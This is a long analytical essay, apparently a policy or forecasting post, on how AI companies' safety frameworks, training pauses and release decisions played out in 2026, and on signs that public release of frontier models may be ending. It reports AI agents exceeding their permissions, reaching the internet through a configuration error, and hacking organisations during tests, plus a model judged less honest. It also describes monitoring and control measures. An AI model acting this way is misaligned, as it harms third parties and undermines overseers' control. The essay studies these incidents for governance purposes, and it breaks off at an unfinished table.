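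On 29 September OpenAI proposed a way to judge whether a training run is safe enough. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a safety case built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and run monitors that can automatically stop training before a model does harm. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would block further progress.

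The proposal covers only training by reward, not pretraining, where Pachocki thinks most new abilities originate, or a model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable. Mowshowitz was unsure whether even full adoption would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice.

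OpenAI took a firmer position on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human oversight. In a September statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI said nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI added that the decision should depend on people keeping control and on informed democratic choices, so a company's own safety review would not be enough.

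### Amodei's proposals to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. It said less about what should make a company stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of AI.

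Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that the government could block models that failed independent tests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei proposing "blocking the training or deployment" of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had also improved. This resembles the halting condition Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors and someone outside the company could enforce it.

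The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more advanced ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may lengthen it. The example below shows how such a wait works, assuming that a successor takes six months to build with the previous model's help and that researchers keep using that previous model during the wait.

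| Research speed with the new model | Time to build a successor, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 4.8 months | 4.9 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 3.0 months | 3.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 0.6 months | 1.0 months | 3.3 months |

A fixed wait makes little difference while AI speeds up research modestly, but it would matter a lot if AI sped research up tenfold, because a new model could not help build its successor until the wait was over, however good it was at research. Anthropic's 14 days would give people much less time to examine each model than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

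The wait applies to a model's use in AI research, so a company could sell the model in the meantime. The public would then get the model before it helps build its successor, which is the order the AI Futures Project prefers for models that can automate research. But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company gave the same reason as for its other delays, that safety and security have to keep up with development.

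Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed pretraining of its next one from November until at least January. It says no incident prompted the pretraining delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In effect, this is a halting condition on training, but it applies to only one model and Anthropic will judge its own progress.

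Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei and the two lawmakers disagree about whether anyone could ever show that such a system was safe. Unlike a threshold with conditions, a permanent ban is based on the assumption that nobody will, or that the risk of a mistake is too great.

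### Shared limits on how capable AI becomes

Pachocki's November proposal would put the stopping point earlier still. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not train a model past it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate stronger models before anyone uses them, and first use normally comes well before release.

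This is more precise than a promise to act responsibly, because outsiders could in principle check both the limit and the milestone. But Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which might be able to settle such details. Unless every leading developer joined, its members would face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

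On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI made a similar idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's essay requires safeguards at each threshold. It also calls for a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may become, because OpenAI thinks people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system.

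The limit on the gap between models' abilities and people's could block the release of a model that had passed every safety test. Altman wants to raise the limit as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable, and says society will have to decide how large a gap it is comfortable with. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

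Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that moves and has no agreed starting value does not yet forbid anything. But the essay commits OpenAI publicly to the view that a company should sometimes not build a model it knows how to build. That goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which always lets a developer continue if its safeguards are good enough.

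### What limits on training would mean for learning by release

A limit on training fits iterative deployment better than a limit on release. Suppose the best public model scores 167 on Epoch's index and every developer agrees not to train a model that scores above 175 until monitoring improves. Even a company that released nothing could get only eight points ahead of the best public model. If companies released models up to the limit, society could catch up while developers worked on monitoring. With the one-year time constant used in the adaptation model, society would close about 63% of its shortfall in the first year.

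If the companies agreed only to stop releasing models, internal progress at 14 points a year would widen the gap between internal and public models by 14 points over the same year, or by about 27 if progress were 1.9 times as fast. Society would have the same time to adapt to the public models but would be less prepared for the internal ones.

The new rules fit less well with OpenAI's claim that developers learn mainly from deployment, because a safety case requires developers to argue that a model will be safe before anyone has used it in the real world. Releases of weaker models can supply some of the evidence, but only if what developers learned from them still applies to the stronger model.

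OpenAI has partly resolved this by counting use by its own staff as deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave employees limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks. Employees saw failures that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although the public had not used the model.

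The example shows that gradual learning can work without public release, at least for faults that employees can recognise. It also weakens one of OpenAI's main reasons for releasing models. The first threshold in its November proposal depends on whether people can monitor a model. Customers can provide little evidence about this because they usually cannot see the model's full reasoning or the company's monitoring systems. Most of the evidence for moving past the threshold would have to come from researchers inside the company or outsiders with similar access.

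Public releases would still help voters, businesses and institutions adapt, but none of these proposals requires a company to release its models. A company could meet every condition, train a model up to the limit and keep it for its own use.

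## How well those rules predicted the releases stopped in 2026

If a company holds back a model only when it is dangerous and lacks adequate protections, someone who knows the company's safety framework should be able to predict which models it will hold back. In 2026 that person would have predicted few of the stopped releases, because companies and governments held models back much more often than the written conditions clearly required.

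### The stops compared with the rules

The table below lists the known cases in which a company or government withheld or withdrew a model, delayed its release or paused training for safety or security reasons. It leaves out Google's thirteen-day restriction on Gemini 4 Argon because Google said from the start that wider access was coming soon. "Arguable" means the company gave a different reason, but its framework could be read as requiring the same step.

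| Stop | Threshold declared reached | Did a written rule require it? | Reason given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview withheld, April | None cited | No | Large increase in capabilities | Partners only; Fable 5 followed in June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June | None cited | No, a US order did | A reported jailbreak | Fable returned after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved customers, June | High for cyber | No, the US government asked for it | Officials wanted to look for threats | Broad release in July |
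| OpenAI training paused, July to August | Critical for cyber not ruled out from 7 August | Arguable | Hugging Face attack, then Astra's abilities | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Anthropic training and tests paused, summer | None cited | No | Breaches during tests | Resumed after several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed, August | Critical for cyber, declared 1 September | Yes | Cyber abilities | Released from 3 September with limits |
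| Meta's Muse model delayed | Unknown | Unknown | Safety and security | Uncertain |
| OpenAI training paused again, September | Critical for cyber, already declared for Astra | Arguable | Agents exceeding their permissions | Resumed 1 October without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra scrapped, September | No new one known | Arguable | Failed alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic pretraining delayed, November | None cited | No | Higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
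| Anthropic general releases paused, November | None cited | No | Misuse protections not yet good enough | No end date given |

A written condition clearly required one of these eleven stops, the delay to GPT-6 Astra. Three more are arguable, six had no such condition, and too little is known about Meta's to judge. These counts can't support a success rate, because the cases are few, some share a cause, and the companies themselves judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The table may also miss stops that a framework required, since a company that postponed a launch by two weeks to finish its safeguards would have little reason to announce it.

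The three arguable cases are all OpenAI's. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards its framework requires while it develops a Critical model must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. On that reading, OpenAI had to stop when an agent got onto the internet or a model kept exceeding its permissions, because these incidents showed that the safeguards were insufficient. But OpenAI mostly explained its decisions by citing the incidents and its general standards.

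### Why Anthropic's policy did not cover Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the most prominent model that a company withheld. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic also writes there that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a comment that quotes the card under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

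According to the commenter, the post took this to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter thought Anthropic was only distinguishing a specific threat from the general danger of an AI that is too powerful. Both readings could be right. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes the specific threat as anyone with a credit card being able to find unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. The system card lists Anthropic's cybersecurity tests separately from its tests under the policy, which suggests that the policy had no threshold for the danger that kept the model from the public.

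When Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report, the policy requires it to publish an explanation of how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a critique on a related forum, argues that the company failed to do this when the policy required it.

Anthropic's decision also affected only outsiders. The company's risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy internal use of the model for programming, generating data and other work. Neither withholding the model from the public nor using it internally every day broke Anthropic's policy.

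### The delay that OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's framework did predict the delay to GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that once OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI held Astra back while it was unsure how dangerous the model was, and began releasing it two days after declaring it Critical. This is consistent with the framework, because the safeguards had improved in the meantime. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another OpenAI test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time when run without the safeguards customers get, and Astra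 never did.

Nobody could have predicted the length of the delay from the framework, because it sets no minimum refusal rate. This lets OpenAI change how cautious it is without changing its rules. It could have decided that 91.5% was too low and kept Astra back for another month.

### What happened when models reached a threshold

The next table starts from the thresholds instead. It lists models that a company placed at a higher danger level than earlier models in the same line.

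| Model | Threshold reached | Protections or limits | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | High for cyber, as a precaution | Cyber safeguards, strengthened at each later launch | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical for cyber | More refusals, more monitoring, restricted cyber access | About four weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic's first chemical and biological threshold | Released with safeguards | None known |
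| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical for cyber, up from High | Vetted customers only | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | High for AI self-improvement | Known public limits concern cyber | None known |

One of the five crossings led to a temporary stop. No company cancelled a model for reaching a threshold. Leaving out Opus 5.5, or counting Critical cyber capability only once for OpenAI, would not change this.

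These releases are consistent with the frameworks, and a reader who expected each crossing to bring protections and narrower access would have predicted them fairly well. GPT-6 Cyber is the clearest example. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI offered the model only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work.

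GPT-6.2 Astra fits less well. The known limits on the public version protect against hacking, but the new threshold concerned AI that improves itself. Safeguards against that danger would mostly apply inside OpenAI, where employees could use the model to build its successor. Customers would see little sign of these safeguards, so outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI put them in place.

### The training pauses

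OpenAI paused some of its training twice. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. OpenAI said that meeting its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to the more secure systems.

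OpenAI's September pause was broader but lasted only about a week. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* attributes the pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* links it to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

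OpenAI now runs its research through a system called Control Room. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must check that its task still has permission to continue. A decision to stop a task takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails during frontier research, every request is blocked until it recovers. Tasks where a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case. These conditions are stricter than those OpenAI had before the summer, and it adopted them after its agents had escaped.

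Anthropic had similar trouble. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

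Anthropic gives a different reason for its November pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. Anthropic did not yet meet that standard, so it waited. This works like a halting condition, but Anthropic adopted it shortly before applying it, so nobody could have used it to predict the delay.

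Anthropic's written policy probably didn't require it to stop in November, because rivals were too close behind. The company was therefore more cautious than its rules required, although critics had feared the opposite when it weakened them.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, while well over 100 people move to security, alignment and monitoring. If the best models improve by 14 ECI points a year, even a full six-week halt would have set Anthropic back only about 1.6 points, slightly less than the average step between record scores. The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% that day according to WPXI, though other news may have moved it.

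### What did lead companies to stop

One possible reading of the year is that thresholds lead to safeguards and restricted access, while stops follow incidents, failed alignment tests and government action. This explanation fits six of the eleven stops: three training pauses followed incidents, GPT-6.1 Astra's release ended because of alignment tests, and the US government caused both stops in June.

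The remaining five fit this reading less well. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because of a threshold, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of dangerous abilities that its policy did not cover. Anthropic also denied that an incident had caused its pretraining delay, and it paused general releases because it wanted better protection against misuse. Meta's delay may have been a response to an incident in which its Muse model hacked another company during testing.

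Incidents do not always lead to a stop either. KTVU's list includes three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May during a test of its cyber abilities. Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, and no pause in its training is publicly known. The companies that stopped may have been more worried or under more public pressure.

GPT-6.1 Astra helps explain why alignment failures can stop a release when dangerous abilities do not. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse at being honest and staying within its permissions. A company can use filters to keep most customers from using a dangerous ability. A tendency to mislead users is harder to filter out because it can affect any task, so the company may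 have to retrain the model.

OpenAI's framework has no threshold for dishonesty, so GPT-6.1 Astra could become less trustworthy without crossing a new threshold. This is one reason the framework was a poor predictor of the model's cancellation. OpenAI relied on a more general standard. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

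Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it gives to users. A model can therefore fail the standard for release and still be acceptable for internal use. If alignment becomes the main obstacle to release as models approach AGI, this difference in standards would widen the gap between internal and public models.

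### Whether frameworks work by prevention

A defender of the frameworks could argue that few required stops are a sign of success, because a company that knows which protections it will need can build them before its models become dangerous. If it does this well, no model ever reaches a threshold without safeguards, and the halting condition never applies.

OpenAI makes a version of this argument. When it announced Astra's possible Critical rating, it said it had prepared for High capability in biology in June 2025, as its models approached that threshold, by strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, consulting outside experts and adding security controls. It also says it has improved its cyber safeguards with every launch since its first model at High in February.

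Anthropic's models also offer some support. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic did not easily find a way to release a Mythos-class model. The company had said in April that it would use what it learned from Mythos Preview in later releases and their protections, and two months later Fable's safeguards made such a release possible. But the policy had not required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so this is evidence for the value of preparing safeguards rather than of the policy's thresholds.

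None of the five threshold crossings led to a cancelled model. Cancellations would be just as rare whether frameworks made companies prepare in time or were so loose that companies could always declare their safeguards sufficient, so the number of cancelled models can't show which explanation is right.

Astra's delay is better evidence because a framework that didn't constrain OpenAI would probably not have slowed the model. The delay also shows that preparation was incomplete, since OpenAI needed almost four more weeks to get Astra ready. But it is not a clean test, because it came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful whatever its framework required.

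OpenAI already had safeguards that it believes would have prevented that attack, but it had not applied them to its own test. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was rated only High, a level at which the framework is less strict about internal use. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the research model that led the attack.

Prevention also depends on developers knowing how to build protections in time. Companies have had years to improve filters for questions about weapons, and can measure how often these filters fail. They have fewer reliable ways to deal with a model that conceals what it is doing. With Astra, OpenAI strengthened protections it already understood, while monitoring of written reasoning, which it may need for stronger models, was becoming less effective.

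## Signs that incremental public release is ending

Outsiders could have predicted few of the stops in 2026 from written rules, so the public probably can't rely on those rules for warning if a company stops releasing its strongest models for good. Outsiders will learn more from what the company sells, publishes and spends.

Frequent launches don't show that a company is still releasing its strongest models, because it could keep launching smaller models and new features for years while the gap between its strongest models and the public ones grew. OpenAI lists five releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator. None was a new version of Astra, because the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

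### Ten signs to watch

The readings below are from early December 2026. The change points are judgment calls. Each is more extreme than anything known to have happened in 2026, so ordinary variation should not reach it.

| Sign | Latest reading | What would count as a change | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | 105 days for Claude Fable 5; at least four weeks for GPT-6 Astra | No public model as good within six months of first internal use | Longer safety tests or a shortage of chips |
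| Internal-public gap | Roughly 4 to 8 ECI points for Fable 5, by estimate | More than 14 points just after a flagship release | One unusually successful training run |
| Share of record results from unreleased models | The best-known mathematics, but few benchmark records | Unreleased models also lead the main benchmarks for six months | Research models built for one subject |
| Share of capability blocked | Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, by Anthropic's count | Blocks on ordinary programming or science, or on a tenth of sessions | A new filter that is too strict |
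| Vetting of individual customers | Required for the least restricted cyber and biology access | Required for ordinary use of a flagship | Checks against fraud or for export rules |
| Products or results in place of access | Proofs and software repairs, alongside normal sales of models | A product runs for six months on a model that customers cannot use directly | Customers prefer finished products |
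| Computing power moved to research | Unclear | Customers' share falls for a year while their usage limits tighten | Late data centres or one large training run |
| Fewer or later system cards | Published for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.1 | A flagship without a card, or no more reports on internal models | One card covers several small updates |
| Rewritten policies | OpenAI still defends iterative deployment | A company drops public release as a goal | Routine editing |
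| Government classification or approval | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Compulsory approval for every flagship, or a classified model | A short test for one dangerous ability |

### Measuring the delay and the gap

Even a company that wanted to say when its staff began using a model might have no clear date to give. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep adjusting an internal model, whereas customers need stable versions.

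How long the public waits for any model at least as good as an unreleased one is a more useful measure than whether that model goes on sale, which is not a sign by itself. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for programming and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it, although it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic explained that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to sell, which is plausible. To measure the public's wait for a model as good as Model 2, outsiders would need its scores on the same tests as Fable 5.2.

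Averages can also mislead if they leave out models that haven't been released. Suppose a company released three models after 60, 100 and 110 days and still has a fourth in house after 300. The average for the released models is 90 days. Including the fourth model's wait so far raises the average to at least 142 days.

The measured gap between internal and public models depends on when in the release cycle outsiders measure it. If internal models improve steadily by 14 ECI points a year, and every ten weeks the company releases a flagship that its staff have used for fifteen weeks, the gap is 4.0 points just after a release and 6.7 just before the next. Outsiders should therefore compare measurements from the same point in the cycle. A gap of 14 points just after a release would mean the public was a year behind at the recent pace.

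OpenAI's perplexity scores are the best public source for comparing its released and unreleased models, because they cover both on the same text. But Pachocki acknowledges in the OpenAI post that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. OpenAI could therefore stop updating them to protect its research, even if its release policy hadn't changed.

### Who gets credit for the record

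Public benchmark tables are a weak test for hidden progress because they mostly list models that outsiders can use. Released models would lead these tables even if every company had a stronger model it hadn't released.

Mathematics is more revealing, because the year's best-known results came from unreleased models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, said they had verified one of these results, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which strengthens the evidence for it. But a company that wanted to hide its lead could stop announcing such results, so a year without them would not show that the gap between unreleased and public models had closed.

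### What the public version lacks

A company can report a low share of blocked sessions while denying the public an entire ability. If 1% of sessions concern computer security and the company blocks them all, 99% of sessions are unaffected. It would be better to publish test scores in each subject for both the public and unrestricted versions.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Vetted customers therefore get a model that is stronger for cyber tasks as well as less restricted. They also have to meet extra identity and account-security requirements.

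OpenAI now practises a kind of iterative deployment among approved customers. CNA reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers and, on the same day, opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer. It planned to extend the new model to the rest within weeks. OpenAI can learn a lot from this about how experts use a dangerous ability, but people outside the programme learn much less. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models.

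If companies extended similar vetting to programming or scientific work in general, that would be a much stronger sign that incremental public release is ending than vetting in cybersecurity, where a company has an obvious reason to check who is asking.

### Results in place of access

OpenAI spent $1.2 million using GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws in Linux and produce repairs, or about $1,270 per potential flaw, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. An OpenAI researcher said the company was using a significant amount of its frontier computing power on such repairs, free of charge. The repairs benefit everyone who uses Linux, including people who will never have access to the model.

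This is good for security and does not suggest that OpenAI is giving up on selling access, but it shows that a company can easily share a model's benefits while keeping the model private. A product or service that depends for months on a model no customer can query directly would be a sign that incremental public release is ending.

A company that stops releasing its strongest models to the public would probably also change how it uses its chips, but total figures can hide this. Suppose a company splits its computing power equally between customers and research, then doubles the total while giving customers 20% more. Service gets no worse, but the customers' share falls from 50% to 30%. Anthropic's quarterly accounts as a listed company may show part of this split if they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research.

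Customers can also track how much usage the same subscription buys over time. If the allowance shrank while the company's supply of chips grew, the company would probably be favouring its own work. In *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, the commentator Parekh (2026) gives rough figures for the current gap. A $200 monthly plan used to its limit provides about 3 million tokens in 36 hours, while one research run inside a laboratory used 31 million.

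### Changes in policy and government control

OpenAI's past rewrites of its safety framework have made release easier. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allowed riskier releases under certain conditions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, because much of it dated from a time when the dangers were still theoretical.

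Independent trackers can catch changes that a company does not announce. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 19 August OpenAI stopped featuring the April 2025 framework on its safety page and began featuring newer documents, including one on pacing development. ConductAtlas rated the change minor and neutral for users. In September, it also recorded small edits to the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most such edits are insignificant, but a tracker that rates their effect on users could overlook one that matters for release policy.

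A change in what OpenAI means by deployment would matter more. It has already cited its own employees' use of a model as evidence for iterative deployment. If it began applying the phrase mainly to internal use, it could end public releases and still say it was following the policy.

Government control is a less clear sign, because a formal system could make releases more predictable as well as slower. In June, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Altman told staff in a memo that the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). If OpenAI accepted several more such launches without objecting, government approval would have become routine in practice.

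An industry standards body that tests frontier models could have a similar effect. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed one, and other AI leaders have endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Siegler compares the August slowdown to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. Normal racing resumes after a caution flag, so a simultaneous delay at several companies is weaker evidence of a lasting change than one company quietly ending its public releases.

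### Early signs and hidden ones

Some signs can appear while a company is still releasing its best models. Others become clear only after it has stopped.

| Sign | Who publishes it | When it appears | Could a company hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | The company, occasionally | Late | Yes, by not saying when internal use began |
| Internal-public gap | The company or outside evaluators | Early | Yes, by withholding scores |
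| Record results | The company, mathematicians, the press | Early | Yes, by not announcing them |
| Blocked capability | The company and its users | Early | Partly; users notice refusals but may miss weaker answers |
| Customer vetting | The company, in its terms of access | Early | No |
| Products or results in place of access | The company and its customers | Late | Partly, by not naming the model behind them |
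| Computing power | Company accounts, analysts | Early | Mostly |
| System cards | The company | Late | No, since a missing card is visible |
| Policy statements | The company and trackers | Early, if at all | No, if someone keeps old copies |
| Government control | Officials, companies, courts | Early | Only if the government keeps it secret too |

The release lag is a late sign because, for several months, a model that will never be released looks the same as one that is waiting for tests. System cards are also a late sign because companies usually publish them at launch. Vetting rules are more useful than either because they are public and a company is likely to extend them before it ends general access.

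Signs become less reliable once companies have a reason to manipulate them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might game the benchmarks used in regulation. Similarly, if a law limited the delay between internal use and public release, a company could call its first months of internal use "testing" and start counting after that.

### What disclosure, evaluators and employees can add

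The most useful early signs are the easiest to hide, so outsiders need sources inside the companies. Kwon and Casper note that the quarterly summaries required by California and New York are confidential, so officials can read them but the public can't learn from them how far the models it can use lag behind internal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets such laws, applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company and "in some cases" to internal ones.

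Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before deploying a model internally and share it with selected employees and government agencies. A public summary with the date of first internal use and a few test scores would be enough to calculate both the lag between internal use and public release and the capability gap between internal and public models. Anthropic has come closest to this by publishing a card for Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public.

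Outside evaluators can check what a company discloses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the work, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

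The terms of this access limit what the public will learn. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's arrangement, under which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

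Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

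These evaluators are looking at alignment and monitoring, so they may never report how long OpenAI holds models back. They could report this with little extra work by stating when staff began using the best internal model and how it compares with the best public one.

Employees can reveal plans that system cards and test scores don't show. The insiders who spoke to Mills in November disclosed a debate about ending public release. Senior researchers also have some power over the outcome. In *AI's rebellion phase*, Fried and Mills (2026) describe a small group of sought-after scientists who openly challenge their employers' strategies, and argue that any agreement the companies make will need these scientists' support. Their public objections could therefore be an early sign of a change in policy. But content employees have less reason to contact a journalist, and few employees know their company's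 finances or its talks with the government.

Lawsuits may be another check. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a case could bring internal records into court, including evidence of when and how staff used unreleased models, though probably long after the events.

### Applying the signs to Anthropic

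Anthropic is the most informative example because by the end of November it had paused general releases of new frontier models without giving an end date. As of 24 November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general halt, according to Exame.

Three signs now point more strongly towards an end to public release. The pause could lengthen the lag before models are released publicly. The gap between internal and public models has probably widened, since METR found faster internal progress and three finished models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's most famous result of the year, the Riemann proof, came from an unreleased model.

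Two of the signs have weakened. Anthropic's Fable now blocks fewer legitimate requests, and more organisations can get the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic still publishes risk reports that cover internal models, and no government is known to restrict its latest releases. Its release policy is harder to classify, because it never promised to release every model and so had no such promise to withdraw. It is also unclear how Anthropic divides its computing power between customers and research.

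None of these signs has clearly passed the point that would indicate a change. Anthropic's last two Fable updates came after gaps of twelve and ten weeks, so even without a pause the next might not have appeared before February 2027. If no new flagship is on general sale by late April, the wait will be twice the longer of those gaps, and a temporary delay will be a less convincing explanation.

The three signs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may share a cause. Assume a 20% starting chance that Anthropic was giving up general release, with each sign twice as likely if it was. Three independent signs would raise the chance to 67%, but three effects of a single cause would raise it only to about 33%. Faster internal progress could explain all three, because stronger models widen the gap, prove harder theorems and need better protections before release. The starting figure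 is only an illustration, but the signs would also be weaker evidence at any other company where they all changed after one incident.

### Four ways it could end

The signs can also help outsiders tell what has replaced the old practice.

| End state | Outside use of the newest models | Signs that identify it | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
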